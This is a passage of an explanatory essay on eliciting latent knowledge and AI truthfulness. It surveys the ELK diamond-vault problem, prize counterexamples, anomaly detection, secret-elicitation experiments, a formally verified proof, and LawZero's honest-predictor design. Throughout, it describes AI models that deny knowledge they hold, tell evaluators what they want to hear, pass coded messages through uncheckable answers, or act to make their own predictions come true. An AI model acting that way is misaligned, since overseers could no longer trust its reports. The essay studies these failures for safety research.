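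AI assistants could first teach people more science. Christiano and colleagues reply that some knowledge may take fewer resources to acquire by training a network than by doing science. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed human that the budget allows.

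Christiano and colleagues' most extreme proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. In the worst case, that model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people could inspect every step of the calculation and still not know which steps concern the diamond. They would need a dictionary from the network's concepts to their own, as well as the ability to follow its calculation. The researchers suspect that the right dictionary would be obvious once someone found it, but they couldn't describe a general test for recognising it.

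They also considered penalising the reporter for how it computes its answers. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs to map the predictor's concepts to human ones, so penalising complexity might favour the translator. But that mapping gets more complex as the predictor does. If the predictor models the world as atoms, translating its state into the number of people in a room may be more complex than simulating a human observer. Penalising computing time has a similar weakness, although they couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would make it work. Checking the reporter's answers for consistency might only teach it to make them look consistent.

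In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000, and give a counterexample to each of the main types. One type rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are useful. But the reporter could use its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, to pass coded information to the second AI.

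The centre wanted a method that works however the network reasons, so one conceivable predictor was enough to defeat a proposal, even if it was unlikely. These counterexamples show that none of the methods guarantees a translator, but they don't show that ordinary training produces a simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### What elicitation has achieved so far

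One reply relies directly on interpretability. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera. In a new case, researchers would check whether the same reason still applies. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two video frames, the image stays the same, but no longer because the original diamond stayed in place. This approach doesn't need a complete dictionary, but it does need a precise definition of an "explanation" of a network's behaviour and a way to find such explanations. The centre didn't yet have the definition, and it thought that finding the explanations might well be impossible.

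Experiments with real models have been more encouraging than the worst case. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Mallen and Belrose, who used linear probes to recover correct answers from "quirky" models whose outputs were wrong. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model, rather than an outside decoder, to report information stored in the model.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they knew it. The researchers tested which techniques helped an auditing model guess the secret. Some techniques used the models' activations, but the best ones in every setting needed only text. These involved writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. So people who can't interpret a model's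 activations may still be able to get it to reveal something it denies knowing.

In these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer or had planted the secret themselves, and people could describe it in existing words, so the results can't show whether a method would find the translator in a case nobody can check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses such cases more directly. During training, the model sees evaluators of varying quality and learns to take that quality into account. It is then meant to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But if all the evaluators in training share a blind spot, the model could learn to satisfy an extremely careful person who would still be fooled by the fake picture.

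### Truth certified from outside

Some claims have a check so reliable that it doesn't matter how the model arrived at them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct, on four grounds:

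1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves this exact statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accept the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

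In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that separate checks at the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 files and found that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. His 265-page draft explanation for human readers, dated 22 November, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses that it does not prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the theorem was true before they had a full, readable explanation of why.

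Nobody had to examine Claude's activations for this. It also didn't matter whether Claude took each step to be true or just wrote whatever would satisfy the checker, because the checker doesn't make mistakes and any proof it accepts is correct.

However, a proof checker can't check whether a formal statement expresses what people mean. Experts had to do that by reading the statement, which they could do because it is short. Nobody has a comparable formal statement for "this drug is safe" or "the diamond is in the vault".

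Events can also provide an outside check. Comparing the Eternis model's forecasts with outcomes revealed its overconfidence, and this doesn't require knowing how the model produces its numbers. But the check is slow, and it applies to groups of forecasts, not to single ones. Suppose a model states 75% and its real hit rate is 70%. For the gap to be twice the typical random error, the number of settled forecasts $n$ has to satisfy

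$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{n}} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } n = 300$$

Checking a model's calibration takes far more predictions for rare events than for common ones. If a model gives each of 1,000 events a 1 in 1,000 chance, about one should happen, and seeing none or two would reveal little about its calibration.

Checking predictions against events also works only for what people can observe. Even if the vault's predictor forecast every video perfectly, no one could tell from its record whether the diamond was there.

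### Honesty by design

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training can still make a model honest about claims that no outside check can settle, without anyone having to decode the network. The proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

Their system takes a statement such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. Training aims at the Bayesian posterior,

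$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context, $P_0$ is the probability before any data, and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if it reports this posterior and no goal influences its answers. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, for instance because the data is too limited.

Their case for accuracy has four steps:

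1. Separate facts from claims. The dataset states measurements, results of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. It records nearly everything else as something a particular source said, for example that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward.
2. Treat the truth of each claim as an unknown. For the record "A wrote X", the system must also estimate the probability of "X is true", and it uses that estimate to help explain why A wrote it.
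3. Train towards the posterior. The training loss is zero only if every answer equals the posterior, so with enough computation the predictor should approach it.
4. Unjustified confidence then becomes rare. Cases where the predictor states more than 95% while the posterior is below 90%, for example, should almost disappear.

This could help with popular misconceptions. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and a website has a 90% chance of publishing it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. One website making the claim raises its probability to 82%, and three independent websites raise it to 99%. If two of the three only copied the other, the probability stays at 82%. If websites are equally likely to publish the claim whether it is true or false, its probability stays at 50% however often they repeat it. A network trained to continue text learns to repeat a common claim in all of these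 cases.

The predictor also avoids the lower bounds on hallucination, because it doesn't have to imitate its training text.

The argument makes strong assumptions. The prior must be neutral, and the data must be informative enough and free of manipulation. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the predictor gets close to the posterior on the questions people ask, from which the fourth step follows almost immediately. Their accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. They specify what sorting facts from claims must achieve but don't give a finished method for doing it. Their design doesn't start from a pre-trained language model, so the argument doesn't apply to current assistants.

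The most doubtful assumption is that the system's unknown called "The diamond is in the vault" will represent whether the diamond is in the vault. Training determines what the unknown represents, and it could come to represent "People would say that the diamond is in the vault", which would explain people's statements very well. The predictor would then be a human simulator.

Bengio and colleagues reply that real facts explain the data more simply. A single fact has to fit measurements, translations, paraphrases and statements by many sources, and an unknown with the wrong meaning would fit some of these badly. This is plausible for subjects where the data contains many cases where people are wrong and measurements show it. It is less convincing for a theft that leaves no trace in any record, because nothing in the data would count against the wrong meaning. Bengio and colleagues treat this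 as an assumption that experiments need to test, for instance by comparing the predictor's answers about a fact with its answers about what people claim.

They also make the system put some of its reasoning into words. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, the predictor gives each one a probability, and these probabilities determine the final answer. A plausible explanation that doesn't support the conclusion would violate the rules of probability and raise the loss. This method reveals only what the system can express in language, so they describe the problem of latent knowledge as "not fully resolved".

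A separate safety argument is meant to work despite this gap. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the answer would raise the risk of some specified harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large. To cause a harm that takes many steps, a predictor would have to underestimate the risk again and again in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that few possible predictors do this and that training has no reason to favour them. They express this as

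$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The inequality itself is simple to prove, but nobody can calculate either number in practice. Experiments could show that $R$ is too large, but they couldn't prove that it is small.

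One objection is that a system rewarded for accurate predictions might try to make them come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. To prevent this, the training signal must never depend on what happens after the system releases a prediction. Later events can be used only as new records in a future training run. Another objection is that nobody can calculate the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system should leave wide safety margins and withhold answers when its approximation may be poor.

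### What a fully transparent network would leave unsolved

If researchers had the complete dictionary and could translate everything a network computes into plain language, some obstacles to truthfulness would disappear. Others would remain because they don't come from failing to understand the network. In this table, "better labels" means more accurate answers for training and scoring the model.

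| Obstacle | Would better interpretability remove it? | Would better labels remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and hidden knowledge | Yes, with a reliable dictionary | Only where people can check the answers |
| Popular misconceptions | No | Yes, if experts know better |
| Facts absent from training | No, but it would show that they are missing | Only one fact at a time |
| Questions with no agreed answer | No | No |
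| Claims no one can check | It would reveal what the model takes to be true, not whether it is right | No |
| Beliefs that vary with persona | No, but it would reveal them | Partly, for facts people can check |

Interpretability would help most with lies and hidden knowledge, because in both cases the network contains information that its answers don't express. Lie detectors are so hard to test because it is difficult to verify what a model believes, and interpretability would solve that problem too. It would help less when a model repeats a popular misconception. Researchers would find that the model believes the misconception, so its false answer is honest, and somebody would still have to correct it.

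If no document records what someone had for lunch, no method of reading the network can recover it. If the network were transparent, we could see that the fact is missing, which would let the model abstain reliably. Penalties for wrong answers are meant to achieve the same result without examining the network's internals. A label can add one missing fact, but it doesn't help with other arbitrary facts. To answer questions about those, the model needs a new source of information, such as a search or a measurement.

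For some questions, people disagree about the answer or about whether there is one. Bengio and colleagues would record "torture is wrong" as something a particular person said, which is accurate on any view of morality, but they don't guarantee that their predictor would find the moral truth. Christiano and colleagues avoid the issue by considering only clear questions about concrete things. Collecting more labels doesn't help. If 60% of raters call a policy fair, a model trained on their verdicts with a calibration reward earns the most reward by stating 60%. That is a good estimate of the chance that the next rater will call the policy fair, which is not the same as the chance that it is fair.

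Other claims have a definite answer that nobody can check, such as what would have happened if a war had ended differently. If a model has reached a conclusion about such a claim, interpretability may be the only way to confirm that it reports that conclusion honestly. But nobody can measure how often an honest model is right about these claims. Extrapolating from other subjects is risky, since calibration often gets much worse on unfamiliar questions, even when the answers are known.

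Even if researchers fully understood a network, they might find that the model has no single belief to report, because its beliefs change with the persona it plays. Suppose it marked "light travels through the ether" as true when playing Darwin and as false when acting as the default assistant. Whether the model is honest when it asserts this as Darwin then depends on which role's belief counts. Von Klinski and colleagues used the default assistant's beliefs as the standard, which is reasonable for a product that people consult as an assistant. Training on correct answers in every role could make the roles agree about facts that people can check. On everything else, developers would still have to choose which role's beliefs count, even with more labels and a clearer view of the activations.
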